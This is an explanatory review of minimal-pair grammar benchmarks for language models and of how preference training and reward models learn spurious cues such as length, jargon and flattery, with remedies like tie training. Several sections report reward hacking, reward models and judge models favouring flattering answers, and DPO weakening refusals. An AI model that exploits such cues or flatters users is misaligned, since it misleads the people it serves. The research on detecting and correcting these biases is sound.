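The middle column is the most relevant to grammar. Gemma-3-27B prefers the correct sentence in 96.1 per cent of the pairs where a 5-gram model prefers the wrong one, so familiar short phrases can't explain most of its success.

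The difference between the columns is harder to interpret. Models might rely on the same short phrases as the 5-gram model, but the pairs that the 5-gram model solves may also be easier in other ways. The 5-gram models and every neural model did worse when "anymore" was further from its licensing word. A longer distance would make a pair harder even for a model that relied only on the grammatical rule.

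Faulty pairs are another possibility. Speakers of 17 languages checked samples of the pairs and rejected 9.6 per cent for lacking the intended contrast. The figure was 30 per cent for English, where removing a negative word often leaves a sentence with another acceptable reading. These figures overstate the problem because a third of each sample was made up of the pairs that models got most badly wrong. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs that people had found.

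### What happens with rare words?

Most words in *BLiMP* are fairly common, so a model may have seen many of the phrases before. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerates all 67 sets in three versions of 67,000 pairs each, drawing the nouns, verbs and adjectives for each version from a different frequency band. Words in the most common band occur about 3 to 300 times per million words, and those in the rarest occur roughly once in 6 to 60 million. In one of the rare pairs, some enterprisers were "lugged" or "lolled" by the gasman.

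White and Arase tested seven base models, which are trained only to predict text. As the words became rarer, the average log-probability per word in the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, with the largest drop in Gemma-4-31B, from 78.6 to 76.0 per cent. One would expect a large drop if the pairs failed to cancel the effect of vocabulary.

Familiar combinations of words explain little of the models' success either. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words from the sentences, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there rose from 17.7 per cent in the common-word version to 86.3 per cent in the rare-word version, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Within each version, accuracy was about 2 points higher on the quarter of sentences with the most familiar pairs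 than on the quarter with the least familiar.

The small average change hides large changes in individual sets:

| What the set tests | Accuracy with common words | Change with rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Which verbs can be passive | 79.9% | −14.1 points |
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 65.3% | −9.9 points |
| Whether "himself" or "herself" fits the noun | 97.4% | −7.5 points |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 65.5% | +9.1 points |

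The three sets with large drops require knowledge of specific words. Nobody can work out from the rules of English that one can readjust somebody but not flounce them, or that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) is a woman. Agreement depends less on such knowledge because a word's ending usually shows whether it is plural. White and Arase suggest that rare words even help with agreement, since they remove common phrases that favor the wrong answer.

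Rare words made the test harder for people as well. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, mostly from sets where the models had done worse with rare words. In those sets, excluding pairs they couldn't decide, they were correct 97.7 per cent of the time with common words and 87.7 per cent with rare ones. The share they couldn't decide rose from 15.6 to 32.5 per cent, and not knowing a word became a more common reason. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two people had answered correctly, the models' drop on a direct yes-or-no question shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear sentences account for only part of the decline.

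### Correcting for length and frequency

Pairs of unequal length need a correction, as do tests on single sentences. A common one is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. Write p for a sentence's log-probability, ℓ for its number of tokens, and u for the log-probability it would have if each token's probability were simply its frequency in the training text. Then

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Subtracting u is meant to remove the effect of rare words, and dividing by ℓ the effect of length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, point out that nobody had a good reason to think these were the right amounts, or that they would be the same for every model. They used a more flexible formula, which they call MORCELA:

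score = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

With β at 1 and γ at 0, this is SLOR. For each model in the Pythia and OPT families, they chose the values of β and γ that best predicted people's ratings of 1,450 sentences, and tested them on sentences left out of the fitting.

With the best β and γ, the larger Pythia models' correlation with people's ratings was up to 0.17 higher than with SLOR and up to 0.33 higher than with raw log-probability. Ratings from two groups of people correlate at 0.86, so there was still room for improvement. The best β was below 1 for every model and the best γ was always positive, so SLOR overcorrects for both frequency and length. The best β was also lower for models that matched people better. Larger models need less correction for frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context, such as the name of a chemical in a scientific article.

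These results also help with pairs. If both sentences have ℓ tokens, subtracting one score from the other gives

score difference = [(p₁ − p₂) − β × (u₁ − u₂)] / ℓ

Subtraction cancels γ and the frequencies of the words the sentences share, so only the frequencies of the edited words still need a correction. The size of that correction, set by β, can change the result. Suppose the ungrammatical sentence's log-probability is 0.9 higher than its partner's, and its edited word is three times as common, which makes u₁ − u₂ about −1.1. With β = 1, the corrected difference before dividing by ℓ is +0.2, and the model succeeds. With β = 0.6, it is about −0.2, and the model fails. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β from single sentences, so their values may not be best for pairs.

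If the two sentences differ in length, the choice between total and average log-probability can change which one scores higher. Suppose a grammatical sentence has nine tokens and a total log-probability of −42, and its ungrammatical partner has eight tokens and a total of −40. The ungrammatical sentence has the higher total, but the grammatical one has the higher average, at −4.7 against −5.0. In many of Güven and colleagues' pairs, the ungrammatical sentence is shorter because "not" has been deleted. They compared perplexity, which is based on the average. That avoids an unfair advantage for the shorter sentence, but Tjuatja and colleagues' results suggest that dividing by length tends to favour longer sentences too much, which in these pairs are the grammatical ones.

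### Which controls are standard, and what can't they rule out?

Researchers routinely keep most of the wording the same within each pair, match the length where they can, and ask people to check at least a sample of the pairs. Other useful controls are less common. Warstadt and colleagues reported a 5-gram baseline in 2019, but most benchmarks still lack one, so Güven and colleagues called for it again in 2026. White and Arase found that existing benchmarks largely ignore word frequency. Their frequency bands reduce the problem but don't remove it, because two words in the common band can still differ in frequency by a factor of 100.

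Researchers who build benchmarks in many languages also need to check that the supposed error really is one. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages by changing the agreement between subjects and verbs. In Turkish, when a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is singular 84 per cent of the time, and both forms are correct. If a pair treated the singular as an error, a model would be marked wrong for giving a correct sentence the higher probability. Jumelet and colleagues therefore used annotated texts to check how consistently each language marks agreement.

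None of these controls excludes every shortcut. A 5-gram baseline can't detect "agree with the first noun" if that noun is more than four words before the verb, and matching length and frequency doesn't rule the shortcut out either. Testing for it requires sentences where it gives the wrong answer, such as ones where the first noun isn't the subject. For restrictions on forming questions, Warstadt and colleagues recommend a two-by-two design, which compares two probability gaps instead of using one.

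A low score can also be misleading, especially for models further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. White and Arase compared Gemma-4-31B with its instruction-tuned version. When they compared sentence probabilities, accuracy across the three frequency bands was 77.4 per cent for the base model and 58.9 per cent for the tuned one. But when they asked the tuned model whether each sentence was grammatical and compared its probabilities of answering "Yes", it chose the right sentence in 88.3 per cent of pairs. The tuned model could still tell the sentences apart, but the probability it gave to a sentence on its own no longer reflected this well.

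## What does a model learn from the difference between two answers?

Training on preference pairs teaches a model to favour whatever the preferred answers have more of than the rejected ones. That can include helpfulness, but also length, formatting and jargon, which reward models have learned to favour, sometimes where people don't. Because DPO trains on the difference between two answers, it can widen the gap between them while making both less probable.

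### What cancels

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so preference pairs contain no evidence about any part of a score that depends only on the prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 6 to an answer to a cooking question and 2 to an answer to a tax question. The tax answer may still be better, because a model that added 10 to every score for a tax question would fit the training pairs equally well.

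In DPO, the term that cancels is a normaliser. Rafailov and colleagues started from a common goal in reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to earn high average scores, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model by this measure gives each answer the probability

P(answer) = starting P(answer) × exp(score / β) / Z(prompt)

where the normaliser Z is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

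score = β × gain + β × log Z(prompt)

The gain is again the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, consider a simple model in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, minus a constant for the prompt. That constant also cancels, and DPO becomes a logistic regression on differences between features:

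loss = −log σ(β × sum of [change in a feature's weight × difference in that feature])

A training step on one pair then changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − σ(margin)) × (feature in the better answer − feature in the worse answer)

where the margin is the quantity inside σ in the loss. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently have little effect, and a feature that is equal in both answers gets no change at all. In Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews, an unchanged word cancels only because two separate training examples balance each other. Here it cancels within each pair.

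Interactions between prompt and answer don't cancel, and a reward model needs them. For example, a numbered list may suit a recipe but spoil a letter of condolence.

### Why both answers can become less probable

Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO raises the log-probability of the better answer by 1 and lowers that of the worse answer by 9. The two changes differ by 10, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 10), or about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the better answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the worse answer's by 15, but the better answer would then be about 150 times less probable than before training. The probability lost by both answers would go to other answers, which nobody had rated.

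Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Smaug* that DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers. They also observed this on common data sets, especially where the two answers differed in only a few words. Matching the two answers closely removes many confounds but makes this problem worse. To counter it, they add a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. The penalty depends on that answer alone, so the subtraction can't cancel it.

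The lost probability can also go to the opposite of the intended answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They traced the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly.

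For example, suppose a model can give only three answers and represents each as two numbers, one for how negative the answer is and one for how plain it is. It computes an answer's logit by multiplying these numbers by the matching numbers in its activation and adding the results. The activation starts at (1, 1).

| Answer | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
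|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 3 | 49.5% | 2 | 46.8% |
| Never | (3, 0) | 3 | 49.5% | 0 | 6.3% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.9% | 2 | 46.8% |

Training on the pair moves the activation along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (−1, 1). One step takes the activation to (0, 2). Both words are negative, so most of their negativity cancels, but "Never" is more negative, so the difference points slightly away from negativity. "No" is now more probable than "Never", as intended, but it is a little less probable than before, and "Yes" has become as probable as "No".

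### Learning from two weak answers

The same cancellation is useful when neither answer is very good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs in which the preferred answer came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with help from much stronger models such as GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate weak answers can make it worse, but in a preference pair the flaws both answers share largely cancel, and the model can learn from what makes one better.

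This method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so nobody has to check the individual answers. Any other consistent difference between the two models also enters the training signal. Some benchmarks, such as MATH, have answers that are either right or wrong, so a change in style alone probably wouldn't explain the gains.

### Two routes for a spurious cue

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out how much weight DPO gives to a spurious cue. They assume that the margins stay small, so that σ is close to a straight line. Take two features, quality and length, and subtract the worse answer's value from the better answer's in every pair. Call the average differences M(quality) and M(length), the average squared differences V(quality) and V(length), and the average product of the two differences K. Leaving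 out a factor common to both weights, training ends at

weight on quality = [V(length) × M(quality) − K × M(length)] / D

weight on length = [V(quality) × M(length) − K × M(quality)] / D

where D = V(quality) × V(length) − K².

A model can therefore give weight to length for two reasons. M(length) may be non-zero, meaning that preferred answers are longer or shorter on average, or K may be non-zero, meaning that differences in length correlate with differences in quality. Moya and colleagues prove that if either is non-zero, the cue gets some weight unless the two terms cancel exactly.

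In this example, M(quality) is 0.4 and V(length) is 1 throughout.

| Row | V(quality) | M(length) | K | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The model learns to favour longer answers in Row 1, which isolates the first route, and to penalise length in Row 2, which isolates the second. The penalty makes sense because, if longer answers tend to be better but win no more often, raters must prefer the shorter of two equally good answers.

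In row 3, both routes are open but cancel exactly. This happens if raters judge only by quality and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality. Preferred answers are then longer only because they are better, so once the model accounts for quality, length doesn't further help it predict the raters' choice. The theorem's exception therefore includes an important ideal case. In a discussion of the theorem under the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one reply says that a model will give weight to how good an answer looks even if the labels perfectly match how good the answer is, however much data there is. Row 3 is a counterexample, and its cancellation doesn't depend on the margins being small.

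But real training can depart from row 3 in at least three ways:

- Raters may like length for its own sake. In row 4, preferred answers are longer than their quality would predict, so length gets a positive weight.
- The model may measure quality badly. Row 5 is row 3 with random error added to the model's measure of quality, which doubles V(quality). Length now gets two thirds as much weight as quality, even though the raters ignore it. Kaushik and colleagues gave the same explanation for why classifiers pick up spurious cues.
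- Training may stop early. The first step changes each weight in proportion to its M, so in row 3 length initially gets half as much weight as quality, and only later steps remove it. When Moya and colleagues simulated raters who judged only by quality, the weights on the spurious cues overshot and then drifted down, but were still above the predicted level at the end.

Measurement error may be the most common of these, because it is much easier to tell how long an answer is than whether its argument is sound.

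### Why more pairs from the same source don't help

The averages M, V and K describe the source of the pairs. More pairs from that source give more precise estimates of these averages, but the weights settle at the same values. Moya and colleagues divide a model's shortfall in new conditions into a part due to too little data, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part due to cues that have changed, which doesn't shrink.

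In row 5, the better answer's average lead is 0.17 × 0.4 + 0.11 × 0.2, or about 0.09. If preferred answers are shorter in the new conditions by as much as they used to be longer, the second term becomes negative and the lead falls by about half. The number of training pairs doesn't affect this drop. Changing the weights requires changing the mix of pairs, for example by adding ties.

Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network trained on simulated answers whose spurious cues were correlated with quality. When they reversed the correlation, the network's accuracy was about 25 per cent, half of what guessing would give, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

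They also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, location, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also gave irrelevant details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which correlated with quality at 0.99 in the 5,000 training pairs. The label always marked the better hotel. Accuracy was 92 per cent when the test data kept this correlation, 74 per cent when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality, and 64 per cent when the correlation was reversed.

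The last figure is above 50 per cent, so the model had also learned something about quality. Because the labels were perfect, raters' tastes can't explain its use of the irrelevant details. The model presumably relied on them because they were easier to learn than a combination of price, location and stars. A correlation of 0.99 is much stronger than one would expect in real preference data, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

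### Length in early reward models

Length was one of the first spurious cues studied in this setting. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets, then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, rated by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes on StackExchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both the better and worse replies.

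To measure how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any increase within a group must come from something other than length. They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The win rates in the table are the share of questions on which simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

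| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to get longer. On all three data sets, the length formula worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

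The simulated raters' possible bias towards length doesn't fully explain the formula's success. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average length of 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time. The model trained with the length formula averaged only 118 tokens but won 56 per cent of the time, so its answers must have changed in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by adding description.

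The reward models seem to be the main source of the problem. Their scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, though the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. When Singhal and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning to discourage long answers, the answers were often much shorter than with standard training, but they were still longer than before training, and the rewards were always lower.

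A longer answer can contain more useful information, so these correlations don't show how much of the preference for length is a mistake and may overestimate the bias. A better test is to change the length while keeping the content the same, then ask people which version they prefer.

### Comparing reward models with people

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of one problem, in which reward models exploit features that correlate with people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used controlled edits to test five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

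For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it contained more of the feature but otherwise stayed as similar as possible. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the version with jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the flattering version congratulates the user on an insightful question. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority judgement with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

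Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. Choosing at random would produce disagreement on about 50 per cent. The reward models tended to give the higher score to the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of 0.36), but people were slightly less likely to prefer that answer (−0.12).

The averages hide large differences between features:

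- The reward models preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but so did people at about the same rate, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of pairs.
- On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random.
- Longer answers won 60.1 per cent of the time with the reward models, which also disagreed with people substantially.
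- The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, though often not in the same pairs.

Flattery was a bigger problem when the researchers asked three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the pairs directly. The models chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted ties. People could say that neither answer was better, and the researchers counted this as not preferring the edited answer. A reward model almost always scores one answer higher than the other.

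#### From a slight preference to a large one

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, raters had preferred that answer 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

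Part of this amplification comes from the test itself. A Bradley-Terry model whose only input was which answer contained jargon would fit the 54.4 per cent by giving jargon a bonus of log(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18 points. In ordinary pairs, a bonus this small would rarely change which answer wins. But if two answers differ only in jargon, everything else cancels and the bonus decides which one wins. The model would then score the answer with jargon higher 100 per cent of the time, although it had learned exactly the slight preference in its training data. The share of pairs in which a model scores the edited answer higher therefore shows the direction of its bias but is a poor measure of its size.

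Even a small bonus for jargon can do harm, because a language model trained to get high scores can get the bonus on every answer by adding jargon, even where the jargon makes the answer worse.

The comparison with people suggests that the reward models also learned the wrong thing about jargon. Raters slightly preferred answers with jargon in the training data, but people liked it less when the edits isolated it. In ordinary answers, technical terms may often come with more accurate or detailed content, and the raters may have been responding to that. If a reward model measures accuracy less well than it detects technical terms, it will attribute some of the preference to the terms, as in row 5 of the example. The two groups of raters may also have had different tastes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues note that features are more noticeable when nothing else differs.

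### Finding cues nobody has listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to choose their five features in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks a text for the pattern. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that are associated with a label both in the first test and in data held back from it.

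The method was developed for text classifiers, but it also revealed spurious surface cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models. A reward model that relies on the same cues could therefore score well on the benchmark for the wrong reasons.

The search on RewardBench 2 was a qualitative case study of the data alone, so it doesn't show whether any reward model uses the cues. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers use such cues by editing each one out of a text, while preserving the meaning, and seeing whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested in the natural language inference dataset MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six.

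## Can preference pairs be added or reweighted so that style cancels?

A model learns to favour length if preferred answers are longer on average or if length correlates with quality, and collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't change this. Some researchers therefore change the mix by adding pairs of equally good answers or reversing the labels on pairs that differ only in style. Both approaches have worked in experiments, most of them small or artificial, and both usually depend on someone recognising when two answers are equally good.

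### How training on ties works

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in spurious cues. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the ordinary preference pairs and picking the winner of each tie at random. The training loss stays the same.

Suppose one answer in a tie is longer and the model gives it a margin of 2 over the other, which amounts to 88 per cent confidence that it will win. If the random draw makes it the winner, the model was nearly right, and training raises the margin with a force of only 0.12. If the shorter answer wins, training lowers the margin with a force of 0.88. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average force is 0.38 towards a smaller margin. For any margin m, the average loss and the average force are

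loss = −½ × (log σ(m) + log σ(−m))

force towards zero = ½ × tanh(m / 2)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. Quality is the same in both answers, so changing the weight on quality can't shrink the margin. Only the weight on length can.

In the earlier example, raters like length for its own sake, so the model gives quality a weight of 0.33 and length a weight of 0.13. Suppose we add ties in which the lengths differ by 2. Because the winner is random and the quality equal, the ties add nothing to the average length difference or to the link between length and quality. They raise only the average squared length difference, which the formula for the weights divides by. Per ordinary pair, it rises from 1 to 1 + 4 × (ties per ordinary pair).

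| Ties added | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| One for every four ordinary pairs | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| One for every ordinary pair | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The pairs need only be nearly tied in quality, because the added term is the square of the difference. A length difference of 2 contributes 4, while a quality difference of 0.2 contributes only 0.04, so random labels on a near-tie have little effect on the weight on quality.

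In the hotel task, where irrelevant details such as lobby size had predicted the better hotel, Moya and colleagues added 30 per cent ties with large differences in those details. Accuracy rose from 64 to 87 per cent when the correlation was reversed and from 74 to 83 per cent when it was absent, and stayed at 92 per cent when it was unchanged. The models trained on ties also saw more data, but that can't explain the whole gain. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that the same number of ties with little contrast in those details gave only 77 per cent in the reversed test.

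Another option is to train on pairs where the better answer is also the shorter one. Each such pair lowers the weight on length more than a tie does, but a tie stops having an effect when the weight reaches zero, while these pairs keep lowering it. With too many of them, the model would learn to penalize long answers.

### Making ties out of answers to other questions

Two equally useless answers are easier to find than two equally good ones. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made what they called neutral pairs by matching a prompt with two answers to other prompts. Neither answers the question, so they labelled the pair a tie and trained the reward model to give each a 50 per cent chance of winning. For a Bradley-Terry model, this gives the same average loss as picking the winner at random.

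They also added pairs in which an answer to the prompt is ranked above an answer to a different prompt. The on-topic answer may be one that raters had rejected, and the off-topic answer may be one they had preferred. So before any filtering, the two sides are equally long on average, which is a form of counterbalancing.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. The preferred answer was the longer one in about 60 per cent of them. They then added more pairs, keeping only those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong, which brought the total to 2.4 million. In the enlarged set, preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

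The new reward model scored 84.2 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 80.6 for the ordinary one. It gained 14 points on difficult conversations but lost 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label data for DPO. The model trained on the new reward model's labels wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent.

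Most of the gain came from the pairs with one on-topic answer, not from the neutral pairs. Without the neutral pairs, the win rate was 51.7 per cent, and the score on MT-Bench, another test of conversation, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31). These results are therefore only weak evidence that ties help.

A reward model could also learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic but still favour longer answers when both are relevant. The method targets cues that depend only on the answer. Agreement with the user's stated opinion also depends on the prompt, so two answers to unrelated questions will seldom differ in it.

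### Which ties are worth adding?

Ties cost computing time, and some have almost no effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculated how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on cues, which they define as the average squared contribution of the cues to the margins of ordinary pairs. For a model with fixed features that DPO has already trained on N ordinary pairs, adding one tie with a small weight reduces reliance in proportion to

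(β / 2N) × tanh(m / 2) × gᵀC⁻¹d

Here m is the model's margin on the tie, and d lists the differences in each cue. The vector g gives the rate at which reliance changes with each cue's weight. The matrix C measures how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in those weights once the weights on quality have readjusted. The number gᵀC⁻¹d shows whether the tie pushes the weights in a useful direction.

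If the model is already indifferent between the two answers, the margin m and the tanh factor are both 0, so the tie has no effect, however much the answers differ in style. The tanh factor is about 0.10 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.76 at a margin of 2. A tie can also increase reliance on style, because the last product may be negative when m is positive. In a simulation with a linear model, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8 per cent of ties.

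Calculating g and C takes a lot of computation, and g requires some measure of the cues. Moya and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative, which requires only the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to each answer. They proved that this is the best choice on average among methods that use only the margins, if the cue differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs.

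They tested the methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks, a version of the hotel task and one in which the preferred answer was always the safer of two. In the second task, the safer answer usually contained more emojis than the other answer in training but fewer in the test. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed, after training on the ordinary pairs plus 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
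|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Both columns include ties, so the difference between them shows only the benefit of choosing ties well. On hotels, 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the budget approaches the whole pool, since both methods then use nearly the same ties.

Choosing pairs by margin doesn't require a list of cues, but the researchers needed one to make these ties. They replaced the irrelevant details in the better hotel's description, or deleted every emoji from the safe answer. A large margin shows that the model relies on a spurious cue only if the answers are equally good. If the pool includes pairs wrongly treated as ties, the model may have a large margin because one answer is better, and this method would pick those pairs first.

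### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Some preference data already contain many ties that are labeled as preferences. Yamamoto and Kawahara found this in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) when teaching a model new facts. They first trained the model on texts about the facts, then used DPO with a reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. In one of their data sets, about two thirds of the model's own answers were factually correct. In those pairs, the two answers differed only in wording, length and format, so DPO lowered the probability of correct answers because of their style.

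Their method has a language model check whether each rejected answer is correct. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is correct, they reverse the pair, so that the model's own answer becomes the preferred one. With p for the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

They illustrate this with five pairs. Two have a factual difference of 1 and a style difference of 1, and three have only the style difference. Ordinary DPO adds them all up, for a total push of 2 towards the facts and 5 towards the reference style. Dropping the three style-only pairs would leave 2 and 2. To cancel the style completely, the three have to push the other way. Here p is 2/5, so w is 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3, and

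style = 2 × 1 − 3 × (2/3) × 1 = 0

fact = 2 × 1 = 2

The cancellation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. If the difference were 2 in the style-only pairs and 1 in the others, the total would be 2 − 3 × (2/3) × 2 = −2, and training would push the model away from the reference style. The difference could vary in this way if the model writes differently when it answers correctly. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that the assumption also fails when a data set mixes formats, such as multiple choice and free text, in different proportions in the two groups. In their data the proportions were nearly equal, and they estimated that less than 0.5 per cent of the style push remained. But this doesn't show that right and wrong answers in the same format have the same style.

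The proof also covers only the start of training. The method cancels the average style difference but does not remove any correlation between style and accuracy.

They tested the method on QuALITY, using 4,609 multiple-choice questions about long texts, which the model had to answer from memory. They also tested it on AToKE, which has questions about facts that change, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year.

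| Training after learning the texts | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures for both kinds of DPO are the best of several taken during training. Over three random seeds, the new method's best results averaged 58.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.75, so the gain is modest. A version of DPO that corrects only for length reached 57.3 per cent, which suggests that length was part of the problem.

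The AToKE results come from one seed but show much larger differences. On two further models, ordinary DPO again lowered accuracy and the new method raised it. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy most, by 36 points, on the model whose rejected answers were most often correct, and by only 1 point on a model whose rejected answers were mostly wrong. We would expect this pattern if the mislabelled ties caused the drop in accuracy.

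It is less clear that style cancelled. Before preference training, the model answered QuALITY questions without giving any reasoning. Afterwards, it wrote about 200 words, including the relevant facts, before answering. Writing out the facts may itself have improved its accuracy. In early runs, training on the reversed pairs also made the model stop ending its answers, because every reference answer finished with the same closing formula and end marker. It then repeated itself up to the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end marker out of the loss.

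Yamamoto and Kawahara did not compare reversing the labels with drawing them at random. Random labels don't require the style difference to be constant, but they only shrink the weight on style. Reversing the labels can remove the average push completely if the style difference is constant, but can overshoot if it varies.

### Does removing one cue strengthen another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that suppressing a single cue can lead a model to rely on a related one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with a reward model and a penalty for each token. Going from no penalty to the strongest one had these effects, averaged over four runs for each setting:

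| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions | 56% | 41% |

Hedging takes words, so a penalty on words discourages it, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to confident answers. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, and there was no clear change in sycophancy.

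The length penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points but raised expressed confidence by only 0.04. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from leaving out useful content rather than from a shift towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this loss of content overcorrection. Because length is partly informative, penalizing it discourages useful detail as well as padding.

They also tested a published correction that removes the relationship between length and reward. Across all answers to a set of prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a larger length bias than before. On maths problems, picking the answer with the highest corrected reward lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

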